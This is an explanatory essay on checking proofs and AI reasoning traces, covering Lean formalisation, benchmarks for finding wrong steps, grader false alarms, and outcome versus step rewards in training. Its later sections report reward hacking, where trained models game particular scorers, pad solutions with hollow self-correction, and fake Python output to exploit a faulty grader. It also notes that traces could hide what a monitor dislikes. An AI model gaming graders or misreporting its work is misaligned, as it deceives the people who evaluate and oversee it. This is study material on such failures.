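Even if the formal statement is right, the proof written for human readers may contain a false step. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument to get it accepted. They give the example of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and say that its Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem as stated in the code, but it doesn't confirm each step of the written proof.

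Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result covers all possible texts, including extremely ambiguous ones, so it doesn't prevent an expert from comparing a particular written proof with its Lean version.

### Repairable and fatal errors

Proof checkers have also shown how many errors accepted mathematics contains. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite systems of symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days.

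The work exposed problems in the published arguments, but none overturned the theorem. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing assumptions. Another 34 departures from the published proof, about one for every 440 pages, were serious enough for Axiom to call them noteworthy.

An error is repairable if a true step can replace it and the rest of the proof still works. A missing assumption is often repairable. For example, a proof may divide by *x* without saying that *x* can't be zero. If *x* is never zero where the proof uses that step, adding the assumption fixes the error. If *x* can be zero, the same omission can be fatal, as in joke proofs that 1 = 2. A grader therefore can't tell how serious an error is from its type alone, and has to follow its consequences through the rest of the proof.

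The most substantial problem Axiom found was in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, say they used a different route. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Kempe's error also invalidated a proof of a true theorem, but it took 97 years to find another proof.

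It can take time to find out whether an error is fatal. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but it had a serious gap, and for about a year nobody knew whether it could be closed. Wiles closed it in 1994 with help from Richard Taylor. A marker in 1993 could correctly have called the proof incomplete, but would have been wrong to say that the approach had failed. OpenAI's three manuscripts may be similar, since a withdrawal means only that nobody had a repair ready at the time.

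In December 2026, Google DeepMind released thousands of mathematics and computer science papers that its Gemini 4 model had translated into Lean. According to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), 1,109 of the records list a key claim as false, which would be about 4% of the 28,000 papers in the headline. This figure can't be taken as an error rate for mathematics, because Gemini may have mistranslated a claim and then disproved the mistranslation. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

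At least one error in the collection was real. Zeilberger (2026) writes that the Lean version of one of his papers exposed a faulty step in the proof of a lemma, a smaller result used to prove a larger one, and included an easy fix. The lemma was correct. He suspects that the referees missed the mistake because they believed the lemma and read the proof a little too quickly. If so, a true conclusion can make a wrong step harder to notice.

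Zeilberger found the mistake obvious in hindsight, and language models make mistakes like this too. Arkoudas and Batzoglou had models write proofs in a simple formal language, then judge individual inferences separately. The models often wrote invalid steps that they rejected when shown the same inference by itself. They were also often better at planning a proof than at carrying it out. An invalid step may therefore mean that the model can't be relied on to apply a rule throughout a long proof, rather than that it has the rule wrong. This is a reason to check its next proof line by line, even if the plan looks sound.

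## How well people and models find the wrong step

Checking a proof line by line helps only if the checker flags the wrong line without flagging correct ones. In most tests of this skill, the checker reads a worked solution and gives the number of the first wrong step, or says that there isn't one.

Graders stop at the first error because later steps are hard to classify. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution that sets *x* to 2 when it should be 3. The next steps may follow the rules of algebra but use the wrong number, so careful graders could call them either right or wrong.

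### Three ways to score a grader

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 reasoning traces that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle. In one trace, the model had to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. Its fourth step leaves out "hypochlorite", but its final answer has all four words in the right order. To score a point, a grader must name step 4 for this trace, or say that there is no mistake if a trace is flawless.

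People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. Few of the traces contain no mistakes (34 of 300 for word sorting and 6 of 300 for logical deduction), so a grader that reports a mistake in every trace loses little overall accuracy by doing so.

ProcessBench avoids this problem. It has 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school to olympiad level, and scores graders with

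F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the share of flawed solutions in which the grader names the first wrong step and *b* is the share of flawless solutions it passes. A grader that approves everything has *b* = 100% but *a* = 0, so it scores zero. With 80% on one and 40% on the other, the score is 53%, lower than the simple average of 60%.

Three experts with doctoral-level mathematics labelled each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more labelled it until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the experts never reached agreement, so the benchmark leaves out many of the cases a grader would find hardest in practice.

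Among the solutions kept, 3.5% of those with right answers to grade-school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% on the hardest olympiad set. The experts also disagreed more on the harder sets, so process grading is least reliable on the problems where it can add the most.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, label every step instead of stopping at the first error. They had GPT-4o insert errors of various kinds into correct solutions, including contradictions, missing conditions and redundant steps (which aren't invalid). Their score is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for recognising faulty steps and one for sound steps:

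PRMScore = *w*₁ × F1(faulty) + *w*₂ × F1(sound)

F1 has a different meaning here. For faulty steps, it combines the share that the grader finds with the share of its "faulty" labels that are correct. F1 for sound steps works the same way.

People scored 83.8 and the best models of early 2025 scored 68.8. Many graders were strongly biased towards approving steps. One process reward model, ReasonEval-7B, correctly labelled 95.5% of sound steps but only 21.2% of faulty ones.

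A grader can be good at choosing answers and still be bad at finding errors. Math-Shepherd, another process reward model, scored 47.0 on PRMBench, where random guessing scores 50. Yet when Song and colleagues used it to choose among eight solutions to each problem, it picked a right answer 74.3% of the time, slightly more often than a model that scored 65.5 on PRMBench. Math-Shepherd learned from labels that estimate a step's utility (how likely it is to lead to the right answer) rather than its validity.

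### From GPT-4 to newer models

von Recum and colleagues list the following scores on BIG-Bench Mistake. The GPT-4 figures match Tyen's results from 2023.

| Puzzle | GPT-4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in the right order | 17.1% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 82.7% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 44.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking objects as people swap them | 62.3% | 92.0% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 64.3% |

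o3 is a reasoning model, so it can work through a trace before it replies. The models in Saffarini's experiment did far worse, but on a different test.

*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to locate errors in other models' answers to difficult science questions. A second model checked 48 of the errors Astra reported, 12 for each combination of model and question set. It confirmed 11 of the 12 in Qwen3.8-27B's answers to GPQA questions. This suggests that Astra's objections to those answers were usually sound, but it doesn't show how many errors Astra missed.

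Models do much worse on records of failed agent runs, in which a model takes a series of actions. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 identified the decisive mistake in 45% of runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still missed it about half the time. The graders received at most 1,500 characters of each step, so some of the evidence may have been cut off.

A high score for locating errors can be weak evidence of skill if the errors tend to occur in the same place. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of AI agents' attempts at scientific tasks, always guessing that the error is in the first step gives the correct answer 68.1% of the time.

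### How false alarms add up

Tyen and colleagues tried three ways of having GPT-4 check a trace. It could give one verdict on the whole trace, say yes or no to each step, or write out its reasoning about each step first. These are its results on the bracket puzzles:

| Method | Flawless traces passed | First error found in flawed traces |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 98% | 7% |
| Yes or no for each step | 79% | 41% |
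| Written reasoning for each step | 14% | 44% |

The most thorough method found slightly more errors than a simple yes-or-no judgement, but it rejected most of the traces with no errors. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra judgement gives the model another chance to flag an error.

The arithmetic shows how quickly this becomes a problem. If a grader wrongly flags a sound step with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one step in a flawless trace of *n* steps is

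1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a grader wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 64% of flawless 50-step traces (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64).

| False alarms per sound step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |

Suppose a developer fails any trace in which a grader flags a step. Out of 1,000 traces of 50 steps each, 800 are flawless and 200 contain one wrong step, which the grader catches 80% of the time. If the grader also wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, the rule fails about 509 flawless traces and 185 flawed ones. Only 27% of the failed traces contain an error, compared with 20% of the whole set, so failing is weak evidence that a trace is flawed. Passing is more informative, since about 95% of the 306 traces that pass are flawless. The rule might suit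 someone who needs a small set of clean examples and doesn't mind discarding good ones. It would be a poor test of whether a particular argument is sound, and it favours short arguments over long ones.

The 64% assumes that the mistakes are independent. At a rate of 2% per step, a 50-step trace gets one false flag on average. If the flags cluster in a few traces, perhaps those with unusual notation, the grader will wrongly fail fewer traces overall.

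Traces are often longer than 50 steps. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had a panel of four models grade 1,920 traces for competition problems, averaging 154 steps. At that length, a grader that wrongly flags 2% of correct steps would flag at least one step in about 96% of flawless traces.

If two graders made independent mistakes, requiring both to flag a step would cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.04% per step, and only about 2% of flawless 50-step traces would fail. It would also lower the chance of catching a real error from 80% to 64%. But *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) cites several studies in which leading models often made the same mistakes, so a second model would probably help less than this.

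### Bad arguments for right answers

Zeilberger suspected that referees missed a faulty step in one of his proofs because they already believed the lemma. A model that grades reasoning could likewise miss a faulty step because the final answer is right.

Mancoridis and Hitzig had ten models write a correct answer with a deliberately false explanation. Each model then judged its own work, without being told that the explanation was meant to be false. The researchers measured how often the judgement matched the original instruction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.58, which for a yes-or-no judgement would mean agreement 79% of the time. When the answer was wrong as well as the explanation, the average rose to 0.79 on the same scale.

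This is what one would expect if a right answer made a bad explanation more convincing. But the same model wrote and judged each explanation, so either the writing or the judging could be at fault. A model asked to write a bad argument for a right answer may accidentally write a valid one, and it would then be correct to approve it. This might be why GPT-4o scored 1.00 and the newer GPT-5 scored −0.05, since GPT-4o may have written errors that were easier to spot.

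Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, had four smaller models look for errors in 600 PRMBench items, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Supplying the answer changed each model's overall rate of finding the first error by only about one percentage point.

The researchers also compared each model's results on three groups of errors. Eleven of the twelve comparisons showed no significant difference, and the effect in the other was tiny. If the tests are independent, twelve comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck.

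An answer key therefore seems neither to help these models much nor to distract them. But Ling and colleagues didn't directly test whether a right answer makes a grader more lenient, which would mean comparing traces that ended in the right answer with otherwise similar traces that ended in a wrong one.

### Model judges and university proofs

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts marked the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. Seven models then marked the same proofs. The table shows the results for three of these seven models; the two approximate figures follow from the others.

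| Judge | Proofs passed | Passed, of those the experts failed | Failed, of those the experts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', partly because its mistakes offset each other. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would pass about 128 that the experts failed and fail about 83 that they passed, for a total of about 211 disagreements. GPT-5.2 Pro would disagree with the experts on fewer proofs, about 182, even though its pass rate is further from theirs.

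Whether the models' marks were too high or too low depended on the subject. On average, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were 0.36 too high in combinatorics, and DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 too low in complex analysis. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts accepted standard steps without a full derivation, while the models required one.

Two of the judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, also tended to give higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, though the correlation was weak (about 0.16). GPT-5.2 Pro did not show this tendency. OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-5.2 Pro, so newer models may be better judges.

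### The format people prefer and the format that helps

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) studied whether the layout of a model's reasoning helps people check it, in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They recruited 50 participants through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 had solved every problem correctly in six formats, and the researchers planted a single error in some of the solutions. Each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and chose the wrong step or said there was none.

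| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on sound traces | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority choice from five attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

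The results do not include a separate rate for noticing an error without locating it.

The format that people liked best, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for checking. Only 57.1% located the error, and 19.2% saw an error in a correct trace. Plain step-by-step reasoning did best on both measures. Preference and performance were closer for the series of smaller problems, which participants most often chose as the best format for locating errors. It came second on that measure but produced the most false alarms.

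These differences rest on few judgements, because each participant saw each format only once in this part of the study, and some of those traces were sound while others had errors. For example, 2 false alarms in 26 traces and 5 in 24 would give the rates of 7.7% and 20.8%. The evidence that errors are easier to locate in plain steps than in a plan is stronger, because that gap is much larger.

The solutions were also short, averaging 3.8 steps, so a false-alarm rate of 7.7% per trace is about 2% per step, the rate used in the earlier calculation. At that rate, people checking 50-step traces would also wrongly find errors in about two-thirds of the flawless ones, even in the format that suited them best.

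### Marking schemes and what they cost

Grading only the steps that the answer depends on reduces false alarms. If the answer uses 10 of a trace's 50 steps, a grader with a 2% false-alarm rate per step will wrongly fail 18% of flawless traces instead of 64%. This also avoids penalising a model for an approach it tried and dropped.

The difficulty is working out which steps the answer uses. Dependency graphs like those in *ReasoningFlow* can do this automatically, but they sometimes miss a link. People find it hard too. When Lim and colleagues asked participants which step led most directly to the answer, agreement between them was between 0.11 and 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

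Under follow-through marking, which examiners also call "error carried forward", a pupil loses marks for a mistake but can still earn marks for using the wrong result correctly in later steps. For example, a pupil finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 might give the hypotenuse as 16 instead of 13. A perimeter of 33 would then earn the mark for adding the sides, because 5 + 12 + 16 = 33. A perimeter of 30 is correct but doesn't follow from the pupil's working, so a strict examiner would withhold that mark.

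*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) gives an AI judge a similar rule: a step is not an error if it "correctly applies valid reasoning to an earlier wrong result". This stops one slip from making every later step count as wrong. But the grader has to redo the later work with the wrong value, which takes longer than comparing the work with a reference solution. The rule can also be too generous if the slip makes the rest of the problem easier.

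Separate scores for the answer and the argument avoid having to decide how much a right answer should make up for a wrong step. Yeadon and colleagues had their annotators judge the two independently, which allows four results:

- a right answer with no error in the reasoning
- a right answer with an error
- a wrong answer with an error that the annotator can locate
- a wrong answer with no clearly locatable error.

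In the triangle example, the answer score is enough for someone who only wants to know how much fencing to buy, but someone who also needs the hypotenuse, perhaps to cut a diagonal beam, should look at the argument score. Anyone with an answer key can easily assign the answer score, while the argument score requires a grader who understands the subject.

A rubric sets out in advance how many marks to deduct for each kind of error, so it can keep small slips from counting as much as fatal ones. On the QEDBench scale, a proof with a fundamental logical failure gets 0.25, while one with only an oversight in the explanation gets 0.9. *Reasoning Jury* grades individual steps by severity. Its panel flagged 8,711 steps but called only 3,681 of them fatal, so a rule that failed traces only for fatal errors would ignore more than half of the flags. That rule would still fail a sound trace if the panel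 mistook a good step for a fatal error.

A model may not follow a rubric even when it is detailed. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric that penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. The correlation between its marks and the experts' barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts routinely took off 0.5 or more when a proof used an advanced theorem in place of a key derivation, although their instructions didn't ask them to. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model's own standard for a correct proof largely overrides instructions like these.

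Expert marking is slow. The QEDBench experts spent more than 1,000 hours on the project, or about 45 minutes per proof, and two of them marked each proof where possible. At that rate, a developer could have experts check a sample of a model's proofs, but not the millions of traces that a training run can produce.

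## Training experiments that compare rewards for steps and for answers

Developers mostly train reasoning models with outcome rewards, partly because checking millions of traces against an answer key costs almost nothing. Since 2022, researchers have compared outcome rewards with process rewards and with mixtures of the two.

### How an outcome reward reinforces a wrong step

In a widely used training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each solution earns a reward. The method then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

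advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in a solution receives that solution's advantage, so training makes all of those tokens more likely in similar contexts if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model writes four solutions of four steps each. The last three columns give the advantage under three different rewards.

| Solution | Answer | Sound steps | Outcome reward | Equal blend | Steps only |
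|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 4 of 4 | +1 | +1.30 | +1.34 |
| B | right | 2 of 4 | +1 | +0.56 | −0.45 |
| C | wrong | 3 of 4 | −1 | −0.56 | +0.45 |
| D | wrong | 1 of 4 | −1 | −1.30 | −1.34 |

The outcome rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The blend averages the outcome reward with the share of sound steps, which gives rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.125. These have a mean of 0.5625 and a standard deviation of about 0.337, so solution B's advantage is (0.75 − 0.5625) / 0.337, or about +0.56.

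Under the outcome reward, training reinforces the two wrong steps in B as strongly as the sound steps in A, and discourages the three sound steps in C. The blend scores A higher than B, but it still reinforces B's wrong steps because it gives all of B's tokens the same score.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often a reward based only on the final answer would reinforce wrong steps or discourage correct ones. They had an AI judge mark every step in about 1,000 solutions that Qwen3-8B had written with its extended reasoning turned off. In the 388 solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of these solutions had at least one wrong step. In the solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct.

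An outcome reward can reinforce wrong steps in some solutions without making them more common overall. Suppose half of a model's traces are sound and half are flawed, and that sound traces end in a right answer 80% of the time and flawed ones 20% of the time. Half of the answers are then right, so in a large group the advantages are again +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 for a sound trace and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 for a flawed one. The outcome reward therefore discourages flawed traces on average, even though no one checks the steps.

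This works only if flaws tend to make answers wrong. If flawed traces ended in right answers as often as sound ones, both averages would be zero. If a shortcut got the right answer more often than careful working, its average would be positive, and training would make it more common.

The outcome reward also has no effect when every solution in a group gets the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. A model that solves every practice problem therefore gets no further correction for its remaining wrong steps. If a model solves a problem only 5% of the time, all the solutions in a group of eight will be wrong 66% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from the outcome reward. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that after one pass through the training data, a model with 1.5 billion parameters still got no reward on 40% of the problems in MATH, a standard set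 of competition problems, and on 78% of the problems in a harder set.

### Two early comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on steps (process feedback) with feedback on final answers (outcome feedback) in grade-school mathematics. Both led to similar error rates in the final answers, and outcome feedback needed fewer labels. But process feedback, or an approximation of it, led to fewer wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend outcome feedback when people need only the answer and can easily check it, and process feedback when people also have to rely on the steps, such as when a reader can't trust an answer without seeing its sources.

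A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a clearer advantage for process feedback. The OpenAI researchers used a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels, about 800,000 on the steps of 75,000 solutions. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether final answers were right. Each reward model then chose the best of many solutions to each test problem. The process-trained model chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, and it beat the outcome-trained model at every number of solutions tested. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process-trained model scored 72.9% and the outcome-trained model 63.8%.

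Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning, so the model that wrote the solutions never learned from either score. Their experiment shows that process feedback trains a better selector of solutions, but not whether a model trained on step scores would reason better. They also graded the selected solutions only by their final answers.

The two reward models had learned from very different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. In place of human labellers, they used their large process-trained model to produce one set of labels for each step up to the first mistake and another for whether the whole solution was correct. A third set came from checking the final answer.

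Step labels worked best. Verdicts on the whole solution came second, clearly ahead of final-answer checks, because a right answer with wrong reasoning did not get full marks. Part of the apparent advantage of step labels therefore came from catching these cases, which a careful grader could also do with a single mark per solution. The rest came from showing where the mistake was.

Lightman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the whole-solution verdict or the final-answer check is the fairer baseline. They prefer the whole-solution verdict because they suspect that wrong reasoning leads to a right answer unusually often in MATH, but they invite readers to disagree. The final-answer check is the more relevant baseline for someone who wants to know what an ordinary answer key misses.

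### How much harder is it to learn from answers alone?

It might seem obvious that a model needs more data to learn from one mark per solution than from a mark for every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a limit on how much more. In their setting, each step has a true reward, and the learner sees only the total for each solution. The learner looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals, then uses them to predict how well a new policy (a way of choosing steps) would do. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in that prediction is at most a constant times

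H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R| / δ) / N )

Here H is the number of steps, N is the number of solutions in the data, and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C measures coverage, which is how much more often the new policy makes a given move in a given situation than the policy that produced the data. If the new policy makes a move that never appears in the data, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

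Before this result, people worried that the data would have to cover whole solutions. Suppose the old policy chooses between two moves at random at each of 20 steps, the new one always chooses the first, and earlier moves don't affect later situations. The new policy produces its sequence 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often as the old one did, but makes each single move only twice as often. The theorem depends only on the ratio for single moves, as learning from step rewards usually does.

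Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from step rewards "up to polynomial factors in horizon" (the number of steps). Such factors can still be large. To keep the same guarantee, the amount of data has to grow with the cube of the number of steps, so going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the required data by 1,000 if nothing else changes. The theorem gives an upper limit, and a learner may need much less, but it is compatible with step rewards requiring far less data than outcome rewards in practice. It does rule out a gap that grows exponentially with the number of steps when coverage is good.

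Coverage is also less favourable for language models than in the 20-step example. The "situation" is normally all the text so far, so the last step and its situation together make up the whole solution, and the two ways of measuring coverage give the same number. This obstacle affects learning from step rewards as well as from answer rewards, so the comparison still holds, but both could need an enormous amount of data.

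The theorem also has little bearing on wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. If the true rewards measure validity, solution B's total is lower than A's, but an answer key gives both full marks, so the theorem doesn't apply to the key. If only the final answer carries any reward, the theorem does apply, but it then concerns how often a model answers correctly, not whether its steps are valid.

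*The Deterministic Horizon*, a later doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), claims a separation of order n/log n in its treatment of when supervision helps, with a gap that depends on whether the reasoning chain is redundant. For n = 100, this is about 22, times some constant. The result need not contradict the theorem, because n/log n grows more slowly than n, and a gap of that size would fit within the polynomial factors that Jia, Rakhlin and Xie leave open.

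### A grader that learns about steps from answers

Outcome rewards can teach a model to find wrong steps if its task is to grade solutions. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had small models read a solution, think about it in writing, label each step as right or wrong, and then judge the outcome. The reward depended only on the judgment of the outcome.

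One example problem asks for 0 to the power of a huge positive number. The solution says that any positive number to the power 0 is 1, and answers 1. Even before this training, a grader noticed that the rule was true but the solution had swapped the base and the exponent. Finding that mistake helps the grader reach the correct verdict, so rewarding correct verdicts also rewards looking for mistakes.

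After training on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests how well models find the first wrong step. Claude-4.7-Opus scored 79.3 without special training. A larger model trained on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues scored 56.5, though it started from a different base model.

Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the grader's written thoughts must reveal about the steps:

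information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H(error rate) − H(D | Y, R)

H is again entropy, D is the true outcome, R is what the grader has worked out before it starts writing, and Y is the true set of step labels. Suppose the outcome starts completely uncertain (1 bit) and the trained grader gets 5% of verdicts wrong (0.29 bits). If the step labels determine the outcome, the last term is zero and the thoughts must contain at least 0.71 bits about the steps. If wrong steps often leave the answer right, the last term might be 0.5 bits, which lowers the minimum to 0.21 bits.

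So the training works best where wrong steps lead to wrong answers. A grader gains nothing from detecting a wrong step if it correctly predicts that the answer will be right anyway. The improvement was much smaller on records of agents' actions, where a mistake often affects success only indirectly. The three models tested there improved by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average at locating the first error.

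### Whether outcome rewards improve a model's own steps

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that training that rewards only final answers improves a model's reasoning. The paper introduces CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and correct reasoning. This measures reasoning better than accuracy alone, although it depends on a grader to judge the reasoning.

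The average-advantage calculation shows why they could be right. It also allows for the opposite result, which happened with the scattered-wall mazes and with two of the three models in *GRACE*. Whether the steps improve probably depends on how reliably a bad step leads to a wrong answer, which differs between tasks.

Faithfulness and validity may change in different directions. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests whether a model's answers stay consistent with its reasoning after counterfactual reasoning is inserted. Basu and Chakraborty report that, in *RFEval*, faithfulness fell by 10 to 14 points after outcome-only reinforcement learning, while accuracy was unchanged. Because the test uses inserted reasoning, the drop doesn't show that the model's own steps became less valid.

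Basu and Chakraborty's own results seem to suggest the opposite. Deleting a sentence from the reasoning changed the answer far more often in models they class as trained by reinforcement learning, including 91% to 93% of the time for two DeepSeek-R1 models on grade-school mathematics. But they compared different models, and the effect of training is easiest to see by comparing the same model before and after it. Their classification is also questionable. The two DeepSeek models are smaller ones that learned by imitating R1's reasoning traces. Grok-4's developer hasn't said how its reasoning mode was trained, so the researchers put it in the other group based on its behavior.

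One proposed reward would make traces matter more. During training, a program deletes a random step and rewards the model if its answer changes. This rewards steps that affect the answer, whether or not the steps are valid. It also penalises a model that fills in the missing step and reaches the same answer, which is what a user would want.

In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), two large reinforcement learning runs did not materially reduce how well a monitor could predict a model's behaviour from its traces. Rewarding traces for looking acceptable could still make them less reliable records, because a model could earn that reward by leaving out whatever the grader dislikes.

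### Why step rewards can favour fluent wrong solutions

The last column of the four-solution table shows rewards based only on the share of sound steps. Solution C, which has the wrong answer, gets +0.45, while solution B, which has the right answer, gets −0.45. This happens even with perfectly accurate step scores, because a solution can get many routine steps right and fail at the one that decides the answer.

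Real step scores add errors of their own. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of finding the largest possible value of

(wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²)

for positive numbers *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The model assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4. The true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. Apart from that assumption, the solution was orderly and used plausible inequalities, and its process score came to 0.736 out of 1. Wrong solutions averaged about 0.56 in their experiments, so a developer who simply added the process score to the reward would be paying for a lot of wrong work.

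Agrawal and colleagues replaced the outcome reward entirely with a process score. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the product of the step scores in each solution. It got 14.2% right on a 500-problem sample of MATH, compared with 39.8% for the same model trained with the outcome reward. The process scores rose quickly during training, while the number of right answers hardly changed.

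A second process reward model then scored the results. The model trained on step scores averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in its training but 0.03 from the second. The model trained with the paper's own method averaged 0.20 and 0.14 from the same two scorers. Both models got under 2% of the answers right in this test, so the difference shows mainly that the first had learned to get high scores from one particular scorer. The damage from training on step scores also depended on the model. A model with 7 billion parameters got 61.0% on the MATH sample after training on step scores alone and 61.7% after training on answers.

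A process reward can also lead a model to write solutions that only look careful. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a checklist score for the whole solution, which gave credit for behaviour such as checking an answer by another method. The average number of self-correction phrases per solution rose from 0.9 before training to 25.4 afterwards. Nearly half of the trained model's solutions looped, and 24% of these were right, compared with 53% of the others.

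In one experiment, however, rewarding only the steps produced the most correct answers. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems using five different rewards. They measured accuracy on 1,319 problems and checked whether the reasoning traces were valid on 45 of them.

| Reward | Right answers | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
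| No training | 33.1% | 25 of 45 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 18 of 45 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not reported |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | not reported |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 27 of 45 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 10 of 45 |

The model that gave the best answers also had the worst reasoning traces. The paper's abstract says that process-only training produced more valid steps, but its table shows the opposite. The traces were also long, and an AI judge often found contradictions in them.

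The reward probably explains both results. It gave credit to each step whose number matched a calculation in the reference solution. The last calculation usually produces the answer, so the "process only" reward included information about the answer. But the numbers could match even if the text connecting them made no sense. Each row comes from a single training run, and Palandye and colleagues warn against treating the differences as statistically confirmed.

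A grader's mistakes matter more if a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately introduced errors into the grader. Moderate random errors only slowed learning. When the grader instead accepted any solution containing the word "Certainly", the models stopped improving too early.

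When the magic word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. Training with the faulty grader taught the models to write Python-like code and present a made-up output as if the code had run. In one case the output was about −33.05, but the correct sum is 79.637.

These graders judged whole solutions, and the trigger words were artificial. But a model could exploit a step grader in the same way if the grader consistently accepted a certain kind of wrong step. A grader's average error rate doesn't reveal this danger, because Egashira and colleagues saw collapse even when the grader accepted very few wrong answers at the start of training.

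### Putting the answer first

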